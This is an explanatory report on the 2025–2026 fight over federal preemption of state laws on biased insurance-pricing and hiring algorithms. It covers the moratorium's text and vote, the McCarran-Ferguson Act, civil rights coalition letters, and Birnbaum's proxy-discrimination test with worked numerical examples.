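# Consumer and civil rights groups on federal preemption of state rules against biased insurance and hiring algorithms

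## What the 2025 moratorium would have done to state insurance and employment law

Insurers in the United States use software to estimate what a driver will cost in claims, and employers use it to rank applicants before anyone reads a résumé. Such software can discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, and several states have passed laws to address that risk. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. Consumer and civil rights groups fought the proposal, arguing that it would remove protections against biased algorithms.

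The Center for Economic Justice is a small Texas nonprofit that speaks for low-income consumers on insurance and credit, mostly through its director, Birny Birnbaum. The Consumer Federation of America is a national association of nonprofit consumer organizations. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of more than 200 national groups that lobbies Congress on civil rights.

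### Who makes the rules

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution and has to begin with Congress. *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a briefing for state legislators by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, explains that Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute which state laws must give way, or by implication, where federal law occupies a whole field or conflicts with a state rule. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide sympathetic to the measure, explains that the 2025 proposal was express preemption.

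Congress often preempts state law by setting a federal standard, either a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. The moratorium included no federal standard for AI. Frazier and Thierer defended that choice by pointing to the 1990s, when Congress blocked certain state taxes and telecommunications rules without writing replacements and left existing law to deal with any harm.

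Insurance and hiring differ in how much existing law people could rely on if state algorithm rules were blocked. States regulate insurance through departments that license companies, examine their conduct and, for many kinds of policy, review prices. The chief regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Some federal civil rights statutes apply to parts of the business, but no federal agency reviews the price of a car or home policy.

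Both federal and state law apply to hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes cover age and disability. States can go further than these laws, and many cover smaller employers or additional traits. A few have added duties specific to hiring software.

### Four meanings of discrimination

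Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. An employer does this if it sets its software to reject everyone over 55.

Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. It occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. For example, a screening tool would have a disparate impact if it marked applicants down for gaps in employment and therefore rejected more women than men, when those gaps are unrelated to how well people do the job.

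Proxy discrimination is the use of a neutral factor that predicts an outcome largely because it stands in for a protected trait. An insurer might find that subscribers to a certain magazine file fewer claims. If the link disappears when the insurer looks at men and women separately, the subscription predicted claims only because it stood in for sex.

In insurance law, "unfair discrimination" chiefly means charging different prices to people with the same expected cost. For example, an insurer might charge one of two equally risky drivers $300 more because its software predicts that this driver will not shop around. Charging a riskier driver more is not unfair in this sense, even if risk is correlated with race in the data. Whether the term also covers disparate impact is disputed.

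### The text and its exceptions

The moratorium was Section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. For ten years after enactment, it would have barred states and localities from enforcing any of their laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would have covered laws already in force as well as new ones.

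The bill defined an automated decision system as "any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" with a simplified output, such as "a score, classification, or recommendation", that serves "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The software did not have to be new or complex, so the definition could cover a regression model that an insurer has used for twenty years to price car policies, since that is statistical modeling that yields a score. The NAIC warned Senate leaders in June 2025 that the bill's definitions could cover calculations that insurers run in ordinary spreadsheets. The civil rights lawyer David Brody went further in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech and Anything* (2025), equating the term with "any meaningful use of a computer". That reading is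 broader than the wording supports, but pricing models and applicant rankings clearly fit the definition.

States could still have enforced any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. That helps little against bias, since discrimination law is mostly civil. The other exception covered a law that:

- (i) has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI, or of streamlining procedures such as licensing and procurement to speed its adoption;
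- (ii) imposes no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, performance, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on comparable non-AI systems; *and*
- (iii) imposes no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, cost-based and equal for comparable systems.

A generally applicable law, such as a state civil rights statute, covers conduct whether or not AI is involved. Frazier and Thierer read the three clauses as separate exceptions, so such a statute would survive under clause (ii). Brody read "and" to mean that a law must satisfy all three. On that reading, a ban on race discrimination in hiring fails clause (i) because its primary purpose is not to promote AI, and the state could not enforce it against an employer whose software discriminated. Brody argued that reading "and" as "or" would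 not fix the text either, because clause (iii) alone would then exempt every law that charges no fee.

Brody's reading fits the grammar better, but it leaves the words about generally applicable laws with almost no effect, and courts are reluctant to read statutes that way. Frazier and Thierer also pointed to the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that Congress has not displaced traditional state powers unless that purpose is clear, though they conceded that its use in express preemption cases is debated. A court would probably have left general civil rights laws in force. But settling the question would have required litigation, which Brody expected to take at least five to ten years, or at least half the length of the moratorium.

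Laws written for algorithms had no such prospect. Colorado's 2024 AI act, since revised, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, insurance and other fields. The moratorium would have blocked it on either reading. Frazier and Thierer, who were sympathetic to the moratorium, advised states to write technology-neutral laws instead, such as stronger anti-discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium forbade states to regulate, so those rules might well have been blocked too.

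The ban did not cover federal law, so an employer using screening software would have remained liable under Title VII. Job applicants stood to lose the protection of state duties specific to algorithms and, if Brody was right, of state civil rights statutes that go beyond federal law.

### From House passage to the 99–1 vote

The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the criminal-penalty exception and the phrase about interstate commerce were late additions.

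H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from such bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to funding. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that the committee's June 5 text left out the flat ban and instead required states to pause AI regulation if they wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure.

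The $500 million was to go through an existing $42.45 billion program for broadband in rural and other underserved areas, and senators disagreed about how much of the larger sum was at risk. Neenan (2025) reported both positions in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. Cruz's office said states could decline the new money and keep their laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Commerce Secretary could force states to take it. Both sides accepted that a state that took new money and then violated the moratorium could lose broadband funds it already had.

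Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the pause would undercut state laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. She and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the period to five years and gave examples of generally applicable laws that states could still enforce. The clause appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a statement by the amendment's opponents. Its examples include laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety and rights of publicity, but not civil rights law.

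The amendment also required that an exempt law not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) predicted that this phrase would produce extensive litigation and might expose general laws to preemption that the earlier draft had protected. For instance, an employer could have argued that a state disparate-impact rule burdens AI disproportionately because compliance requires testing every model.

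The deal lasted less than two days. Blackburn, citing problems with the language, joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Congress passed the bill without the moratorium, and President Trump signed it on July 4.

The margin of the Senate vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported for the Associated Press that Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Blackburn's floor speech was about children and entertainers. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about bias in hiring or insurance software.

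### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

State insurance law also had a defense that state employment law lacked. Until 1944, the Supreme Court held that insurance was not commerce, which left the business almost entirely to the states. That year the Court reversed itself and applied federal antitrust law to insurers. Congress worried that the ruling would undermine state regulation and responded within a year.

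Under section 2(b) of the *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (1945), courts may not read an act of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance", unless the federal act "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Lawyers call this reverse preemption, because the state law prevails over the federal one. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999), and that test would have applied to the House moratorium.

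1. *Does the federal statute specifically relate to insurance?* Section 43201(c) did not mention insurance. It was a general law about AI.
2. *Did the state enact its law to regulate the business of insurance?* A statute on insurance rates clearly qualifies. So does Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of outside consumer data, in the view of a former Maryland insurance commissioner, Birrane (2025), in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers*. A general civil rights act, or an AI law that covers insurers along with employers and landlords, is a harder case.
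3. *Would the federal statute invalidate, impair or supersede the state law?* The Court took "invalidate" to mean making a law ineffective, generally without a replacement. A ten-year ban on enforcement does just that.

In *Humana*, policyholders accused a health insurer of hiding hospital discounts from them and sued under the federal racketeering statute. The Court allowed the suit because the statute reinforced state policy by punishing conduct Nevada already prohibited. The moratorium would have stopped states from carrying out their own policies, so the insurance regulators' case was much stronger than Humana's.

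The argument that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 would have protected state insurance rules from the moratorium was not certain to win. The act is a rule for interpreting federal statutes, and a later Congress can override it. Defenders of the moratorium could have argued that a ban on enforcing "any law or regulation" of automated decision systems left nothing to interpret. Under the Senate version, a state that accepted federal money on condition that it pause its AI rules would arguably have given them up by agreement, and a grant condition does not obviously "invalidate" a state law, as the act uses that word.

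State insurance rules would have been more likely to survive the moratorium than state laws on hiring algorithms, which had no comparable shield. Yet federal law offers consumers the least protection in insurance, while Title VII would still have applied to employment.

The NAIC made the reverse-preemption argument in a footnote to its June letter, but warned that someone would have to bring the challenge and that, until courts resolved it, insurers and regulators would be in "a state of legal ambiguity" about what states could enforce. An insurer told to test its pricing model for bias could cite the moratorium and refuse until the appeals ended. The NAIC therefore asked the Senate to drop the moratorium or explicitly exempt insurance. On December 4, while Congress was discussing another moratorium, the NAIC (2025) repeated the request and extended its warning to any version without an express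 exemption. The regulators were defending their own authority, but their legal argument closely follows the wording of the 1945 act.

A week later, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Section 2(b) restricts the reading of an "Act of Congress", and Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes, But the Need for Good Governance* notes that an executive order is not one. For the same reason, however, the order cannot preempt state law by itself.

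## The coalition letters, from the 2025 moratorium to the 2026 House bill

Unlike the NAIC, which wrote to Congress only about insurance, consumer and civil rights groups wrote about AI as a whole. The groups devoted little of their joint 2025 letters to insurance pricing or hiring. The letters matter here mainly for their legal claim that a ban on state AI rules would also hamper ordinary civil rights law.

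### Three letters against the moratorium

The first letter went to House leaders on May 19, 2025, three days before the House vote. Demand Progress, the advocacy group that organized it, announced it under the title *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* and said more than 140 other organizations backed it. They included the Consumer Federation of America, the Leadership Conference, the National Employment Law Project and the National Fair Housing Alliance, along with unions, environmental groups and local arts councils.

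The signers asked Congress to reject the moratorium outright. Their letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which the National Consumer Law Center posted, listed hiring first among the areas of life that AI increasingly shapes, ahead of housing, health care, policing and financial services. But the harms they documented were biased medical decisions, fake intimate images of women and girls, and chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors. They gave no example of a biased hiring tool and never mentioned insurance. In a Senate version dated June 25, 2025, with the same title, they also objected to the broadband condition and told senators that no form of the moratorium was acceptable.

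On June 12 the Leadership Conference and more than 50 other groups asked senators to strip the ban from the bill, as Axios reported in *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and several employment-law organizations signed, but the Consumer Federation did not. The Leadership Conference took its examples mostly from policing, housing, health care and public benefits. It noted that six of the seven known victims of misidentification by facial recognition were Black, and that screening software had recommended that landlords reject qualified Black and Latino renters. It addressed hiring and insurance only indirectly, in a sentence about losing the Colorado AI Act, which covered both.

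The third round of letters responded to the Cruz-Blackburn amendment. On June 30, more than 130 organizations, including the Consumer Federation and the NAACP, urged Senate leaders to strike the moratorium. They argued that states had written many recent laws in response to algorithms, so those laws burden AI by design and would fail the amendment's "undue or disproportionate burden" test. They cited child safety and performers' likenesses as examples but did not mention discrimination. The Consumer Federation made the same objection to the burden test in its own statement, *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025).

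The Leadership Conference opposed the amendment in a separate letter that it signed alone. It warned senators that it would count the vote in their ratings, and it raised the civil rights point that the larger coalition had left out.

The Center for Economic Justice signed none of these letters. The letters probably use child safety and deepfakes as examples because these issues trouble legislators of both parties and so could win votes. As a result, the letters contain almost no evidence about bias in insurance or hiring.

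### Would general civil rights law have survived?

In its June 12 letter, the Leadership Conference argued that the moratorium "could also frustrate enforcement of generally applicable laws", including civil rights laws that already prohibit algorithmic discrimination. It cited David Brody, who argued that the word "and" in the moratorium's exceptions would have made such laws unenforceable against software.

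Brody also argued that the word "enforce" meant the moratorium would stop private suits under state law as well as cases brought by an attorney general. This argument relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court held that constitutional limits on states apply even when a state court decides a private lawsuit. Another clause saved general laws if they treat AI and comparable non-AI systems in the same manner. Brody argued that this clause might not apply where software does something nobody could do without a computer, because there is nothing to compare it with.

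Frazier and Thierer conceded that the bill did not define "regulating" and that courts would have to decide whether the word covered general laws that incidentally affect AI. They expected the exception to protect those laws either way.

The two other main contributions to the debate said less about this question than their positions might suggest. In *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*, Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Winters of the Consumer Federation (2025) correctly said that the ban covered "essentially all existing AI laws or regulations", but did not argue that it would also override general civil rights law. Fung (2025), in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, written for the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, supported a shorter pause without discussing the exception. Fung worried that a ten-year freeze could leave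 people harmed by AI with "no recourse", which is hard to reconcile with Frazier and Thierer's assurance that existing law would fill the gap.

An example shows how much the wording mattered. Suppose a firm with 12 employees buys software that scores job applicants. The software advances 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, and the firm cannot show that the score predicts job performance. Title VII does not cover an employer this small, but the state's civil rights statute does. That statute also allows disparate impact claims, so the state sues under it.

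- *On Frazier and Thierer's reading*, the case goes ahead. A manager who scored résumés with a paper checklist and got the same result would also be liable, so the statute treats the two methods alike.
- *On Brody's reading*, the court dismisses the case without looking at the numbers, because the statute does not meet all three conditions. A rejected applicant who sued the firm privately in state court would lose for the same reason.

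If the firm had 50 employees, its applicants could still bring a Title VII claim under either reading, although the federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. The small firm's applicants would have no such federal claim.

Brody's point about comparable systems makes little difference in this example, because people scored résumés long before computers did. They also priced car insurance from printed tables. The point has more force against software that rates drivers second by second from their phones' motion sensors. For insurance, the state must also first have a law that covers disparate impact in that industry.

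A court would probably have preserved general civil rights laws, so the Leadership Conference was fair to write "could" on June 12, but its later letter went too far in asserting that the amended text "would prevent the enforcement" of state civil rights laws. The May letter also went too far in calling the moratorium a "total immunity provision", since federal law and state criminal law would still have applied.

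The May signers' better argument, which does not depend on how a court reads "and", was that without transparency rules, regulators would struggle to enforce even general laws such as antidiscrimination statutes. The moratorium did bar AI-specific documentation requirements. A rejected applicant may never learn that software produced the score, and a state that does not suspect discrimination has no reason to sue. The signers went too far in calling the necessary transparency "virtually impossible" in many cases, because a state that sues can demand the firm's records and compare outcomes by race, but states would bring fewer such cases.

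### The argument about conflicting state rules

Supporters of preemption mostly argued about cost. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. They cited proposals in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting and outside audit requirements for AI developers, and argued that small companies would find these requirements hardest to meet.

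Fung compared state AI laws to state privacy laws. After California acted in 2018, about 20 states passed comprehensive privacy statutes that differ on consent, on opting out and on whether individuals can sue. Fung argued that a company cannot simply follow the strictest one everywhere, because the statutes differ in structure. Fung cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that privacy laws in all 50 states would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. State laws also helped block federal privacy bills in 2022 and 2024, because members of Congress from states with strong laws did not want to weaken them. Fung therefore wanted Congress to pass ordinary legislation pausing state AI laws for three years while it wrote a federal one.

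Williams and Winters replied that the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on business. Many of the 1,000 would only have set up task forces or paid for governments to adopt AI. Colorado alone had passed a broad law on automated decisions, and the bills under debate elsewhere largely copied it, so companies would not have needed a separate compliance system for each state. After the Senate vote, Thierer predicted that California and New York would now shape national policy. Winters and Weiland (2025) disputed that too in *Debunking The Deregulators*.

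The groups had the better argument on the facts of 2025. Fung also wrote that no state had yet passed comprehensive AI regulation, and the trillion-dollar figure applies to a hypothetical set of privacy laws. Fung's political argument is stronger, because agreement on a federal standard gets harder once many states have their own laws. But that argument supports a pause only if Congress then acts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, objected to the ten-year version on that ground in an op-ed that the Senate Commerce Committee quoted in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

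The cost argument is also weaker for insurers than for most companies, since insurers already deal with a separate regulator in each state. It is more plausible for a vendor that sells one hiring tool nationwide and might have to audit it by several methods.

### The executive order and the White House framework

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November, months after the Senate vote, that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. Some congressional leaders tried and failed to add it to the annual defense bill. President Trump then issued the December executive order, whose stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

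The leaders of eight civil rights organizations responded to the order in a joint statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They pointed out that telling White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal was an implicit admission of the order's limits. Their main concern was pressure on the states, since the order singled out laws on algorithmic discrimination and threatened states' broadband money. Bias was the central subject of this statement, and Janai Nelson of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund put employment first among the fields at risk.

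Supporters also narrowed their request. In January 2026, a coalition led by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity asked Congress in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) to temporarily preempt AI-specific state laws. The White House published its legislative framework in March. According to the National Law Review, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep authority over child safety, fraud and consumer protection, among other things. Government Technology reported that states also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for activity that is lawful without it.

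In hiring, an employer could not use that last limit as a defense to a bias claim, because race discrimination is unlawful with or without AI. But screening applicants is lawful without AI, so an employer could argue that a state rule requiring audits of screening software burdens a lawful activity.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft was meant to gather comments before formal introduction. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state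 laws* (2026). It would also turn several state safety laws for the most powerful models into national standards.

Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that states would keep laws on the deployment or use of AI, common-law claims such as product liability, and general laws on civil rights and labor. The 2025 moratorium had no comparable protection for rules on the use of AI.

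On June 18, more than 130 groups, including the Consumer Federation, asked Congress to reject the bill. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), concerns the same draft, since the signers mention its three-year term and cite Trahan's list of the laws it would displace. They asked for federal minimum standards that states could exceed, and objected that the draft set a maximum.

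They argued mainly that development and use cannot be separated. If a state forbids an algorithm that denies loans based on race, they wrote, a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model, and it will argue that the state is regulating development. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applied this argument to employment. It argued that only developers can fix a biased model, and that the evidence of discrimination is in records that only they control.

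Both claims are too strong for an ordinary hiring case. An employer can stop using a tool, change the passing score or have a person review the rejections. The first evidence of disparate impact is how many people from each group the tool advanced, and the employer has those numbers. The developer's records matter more at the next stage, when the parties argue about why the tool produced the gap and whether a fairer version was available. A state law that forbids biased hiring does not "specifically" regulate development just because a vendor responds by retraining its model.

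Insurers are a harder case because many build their own pricing models, so they are both developers and users. If a state required an insurer to test a model for racial bias before using it, the regulator would call this a condition on use, and the insurer would call it a rule about development. *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) gives the insurer some support, reporting that the draft treats mandatory testing before a model's public release as development. But an insurer does not release its pricing model to the public, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act might protect the state rule anyway.

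The table gives the likeliest answer, for each proposal, to whether a state could still enforce four kinds of rule.

| State rule | House moratorium, 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights statute, applied to an employer's scoring software | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Duty on employers to audit screening software or tell applicants about it | No | Doubtful | Yes |
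| Duty on software makers to test training data for bias | No | No | Not for three years |
| Duty on insurers to test pricing models they built | Only with help from McCarran-Ferguson | Doubtful | Probably |

The June 2026 signers had an answer to this kind of analysis: "Preemption does not have to win in court to win." A state attorney general with a small budget may drop a sound case if the defendant can first argue for years about the word "development". The ban's three-year limit reduces what states could lose, but the ban might expire before courts settle the question. The signers' prediction about litigation is reasonable, though they offered little evidence for it. Their only citation on hiring bias was a 2018 news report about a recruiting tool that Amazon had abandoned.

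Public Citizen, another consumer group, objected instead that the draft did not address employment discrimination, Rozen and Shepardson reported. That is true, but the omission would also leave most state law on employment discrimination in force.

### What the groups want instead

On July 16, 2026, the Leadership Conference and 29 other organizations wrote to a House Democratic commission on AI. *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) opposed any preemption and asked Congress to make both developers and users of AI legally liable for disparate impact. It also called for mandatory bias audits in several fields, including employment and insurance, and a right for individuals to sue. None of the earlier coalition letters had named insurance.

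The signers also explained how a hiring tool can discriminate without anyone intending it. If a company trains software to mark applicants as "qualified" when they resemble past hires, and most past hires were white, the software will tend to rate white applicants higher. Victims could rarely prove intent in such a case, which is why the groups put so much weight on disparate impact. The explanation is sound, but it does not establish how often real tools behave this way.

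The Consumer Federation did not sign that letter, and its federal agenda mostly covers other issues. In its *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"*, Winters urged Congress to drop the draft and pass bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, chatbot liability, data centers and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set individual prices). In September 2026 the federation published *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, which it presented as a proposal to address the harm AI is doing to people now.

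As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the House draft or any other general preemption of state AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers in September. EPIC was still contesting each federal attempt at preemption in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected differing state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thought the new Congress might pass a federal standard.

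## Insurance pricing and claims: Birny Birnbaum and the Consumer Federation of America

The case that insurers' algorithms discriminate comes mainly from older work by Birny Birnbaum's Center for Economic Justice and the Consumer Federation of America, rather than from the coalition letters. Unlike the Consumer Federation, Birnbaum does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium or the December 2025 executive order. Green (2026), in *Why insurance AI strategy must start with outcomes*, reported his views on AI at some length but none on preemption. Birnbaum told Green that AI could make insurance cheaper and easier to get, for instance by identifying homes that need stronger roofs, but that insurers could use the same data to drop those homes.

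### Why Birnbaum calls proxies unfair

Birnbaum was chief economist at the Texas insurance department in the 1990s, and he argues in insurers' own terms. His position is clearest in the Center for Economic Justice's *Proposed Guidance / Model Bulletin* (2023), which he wanted state regulators to issue. It recognizes two kinds of unfair discrimination. The first is the familiar actuarial kind, treating people differently when they cost the same to insure, and the second is discrimination on the basis of a protected trait such as race.

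Using a factor that predicts claims only because it predicts race is proxy discrimination. The factor has no link to cost of its own, so the insurer has no actuarial reason to use it, and the resulting price difference follows race.

This claim is narrower than Birnbaum's earlier one. The Center for Economic Justice (2020) asked regulators to recognize disparate impact as unfair discrimination, and used "disparate impact" and "proxy discrimination" interchangeably. The 2023 text distinguishes the two. Under that text, a factor with its own link to cost may still disadvantage Black customers more, in which case insurers should look for a fairer alternative but have not broken the rule.

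The center wanted insurers to test every system that affects customers, starting with antifraud software and moving to pricing and claims settlement within a year. Its 2020 paper illustrated the concern with a score that the data company TransUnion sold to insurers. The score drew on court records, including charges later dismissed. In Ferguson, Missouri, the Justice Department found that Black residents were 67% of the population and 93% of those arrested. A score built on such records would carry the pattern of policing into insurance prices. The example shows how bias could enter a model, but not how much the score changed anyone's premium.

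### Testing for a proxy

Birnbaum's test borrows a technique that insurers already use. An insurer building one car insurance model for the whole country adds a variable for the state, so that differences in state injury law do not distort the other factors. Birnbaum would have insurers add the protected trait in the same way while they develop a model, and take it out before the model prices anyone. In simplified form:

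expected cost = *a* + *b* × (poor credit) + *c* × (group)

The last term is needed for *b* to measure the effect of credit among people in the same group, because otherwise *b* would also include any difference between the groups that is correlated with credit.

Take two invented groups of 100 drivers. Each driver in the first group costs the insurer $500 a year and each driver in the second costs $700, whatever their credit. In the first group 20% have poor credit, and in the second 80% do. An insurer that looks only at credit will set these prices:

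| Drivers | Number | Cost of each | Price based on credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, good credit | 80 | $500 | $540 |
| First group, poor credit | 20 | $500 | $660 |
| Second group, good credit | 20 | $700 | $540 |
| Second group, poor credit | 80 | $700 | $660 |

The 100 drivers with good credit cost $540 on average, because 80 cost $500 and 20 cost $700. Drivers with poor credit have the reverse mix and average $660, so poor credit seems to add $120. Once the model includes group, the effect of credit falls to zero and the effect of group is $200.

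Under the center's 2023 proposal, an insurer could not use a factor that loses 75% of its predictive power when the control is added to the model, measured by either its coefficient or its statistical strength. Credit loses all of its predictive power here, so the insurer would have to drop it.

The threshold gives insurers considerable leeway. If poor credit really added $50 to each driver's cost, the gap would be $170 before the control and $50 after it, a fall of 71%, and credit would pass. The 2020 version was stricter in effect, because an insurer that set its prices from the controlled model would charge only $50.

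Birnbaum illustrated the method with an imagined factor perfectly correlated with being Black, which he wrote would lose all its explanatory power to the control variable. A regression cannot show that, because it cannot divide an effect between two identical variables. The method does work for imperfect proxies, which are the realistic case.

The test also needs data on race, which most insurers do not collect. The center would have them estimate race from names and addresses. Errors in those estimates weaken the control for race, so a proxy for race could still appear somewhat predictive and pass the test.

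### The insurers' reply

Insurers say they base prices on risk and don't consider race. In the example, drivers with poor credit do cost $660 on average. If the insurer stopped using credit and charged everyone $600, each price would be wrong by $100, compared with an average of $64 when it uses credit.

Birnbaum answers that the extra accuracy comes entirely from charging by group. If the groups are racial, legislatures have already forbidden that, regardless of the cost data. He has the better argument when a factor loses all its predictive power, as here. But the control variable also reflects any unmeasured cause that differs between the groups, such as heavier traffic where the second group lives. In that case the insurer should measure traffic, which would make its prices fairer and more accurate.

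Insurers also argue that the law does not require such tests. State rating laws typically forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates and contain no disparate-impact rule. According to the 2020 paper, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association held that even a perfect proxy for race would not be unfair discrimination, though this is an opponent's account. The legal argument is strong against a general disparate-impact standard but weaker against Birnbaum's 2023 definition, because a factor with no independent link to cost arguably fails the actuarial test that insurers accept.

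### The NAIC's 2023 bulletin

In August 2020 the NAIC adopted principles on AI that encouraged insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination. Three years later it drafted a bulletin for states to issue. According to the draft, which appears with the industry's edits in comments collected by the NAIC (2023), direct testing was difficult because reliable demographic data were scarce, so regulators would rely heavily on insurers' own governance: written programs, internal audits and risk controls. Birnbaum's competing text would have required insurers to run the tests and to estimate race.

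Much of the argument was about the word "bias", which the draft defined and used throughout. The American Council of Life Insurers asked regulators to replace it with "unfair discrimination", which state law already defines. Regulators dropped the definition but left the word in five places. Hilton (2023) reported in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* that Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies objected at the final committee meeting that the word set a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws".

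Birnbaum then proposed the same substitution the life insurers had wanted. He could accept their phrase because he thought it already covered proxies. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, preferred to delete "bias" altogether because regulators did not agree on its meaning. The committee advanced the bulletin, with Iowa abstaining, and the NAIC adopted it on December 4, 2023.

The bulletin does not address proxy discrimination. Kathleen Birrane, who led the work as Maryland's commissioner, later said that regulators disagreed so deeply about the concept that including it would have prevented adoption. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) also reported Birnbaum's verdict that the bulletin told insurers to "obey the law" without telling them how. Both accounts are plausible. A consensus document could reach many states quickly, but only by leaving out the question consumer advocates most wanted answered.

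In early 2024 Birnbaum stepped down as an NAIC consumer representative after 25 years. The NAIC pays these representatives' travel costs so they can speak for consumers at its meetings. He told ThinkAdvisor (*Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role*) that he no longer thought the work did much good and that there were better ways to improve consumer protection. The concerns he mentioned included structural racism in insurance and deceptive practices in life insurance, but he did not name the AI bulletin as his reason for leaving.

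### Evidence from claims and prices

The most direct evidence on claims comes from a lawsuit against State Farm. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, allege that the company's software flags Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny. A storm tore the roof membrane off Wynn's townhome and those next door. Wynn says State Farm took about three months longer to handle her claim than a white neighbor's, and covered less of the damage.

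The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm homeowners in the Midwest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) gives these results:

| Experience with a claim | White homeowners | Black homeowners | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed it within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
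| State Farm asked for more material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The difference in paperwork is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in contacts is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The complaint does not state whether the survey adjusted for the kind of damage, the size of the claim or anything other than race. The survey is reasonable evidence that Black customers had a harder time with their claims, but it cannot show that software was the cause.

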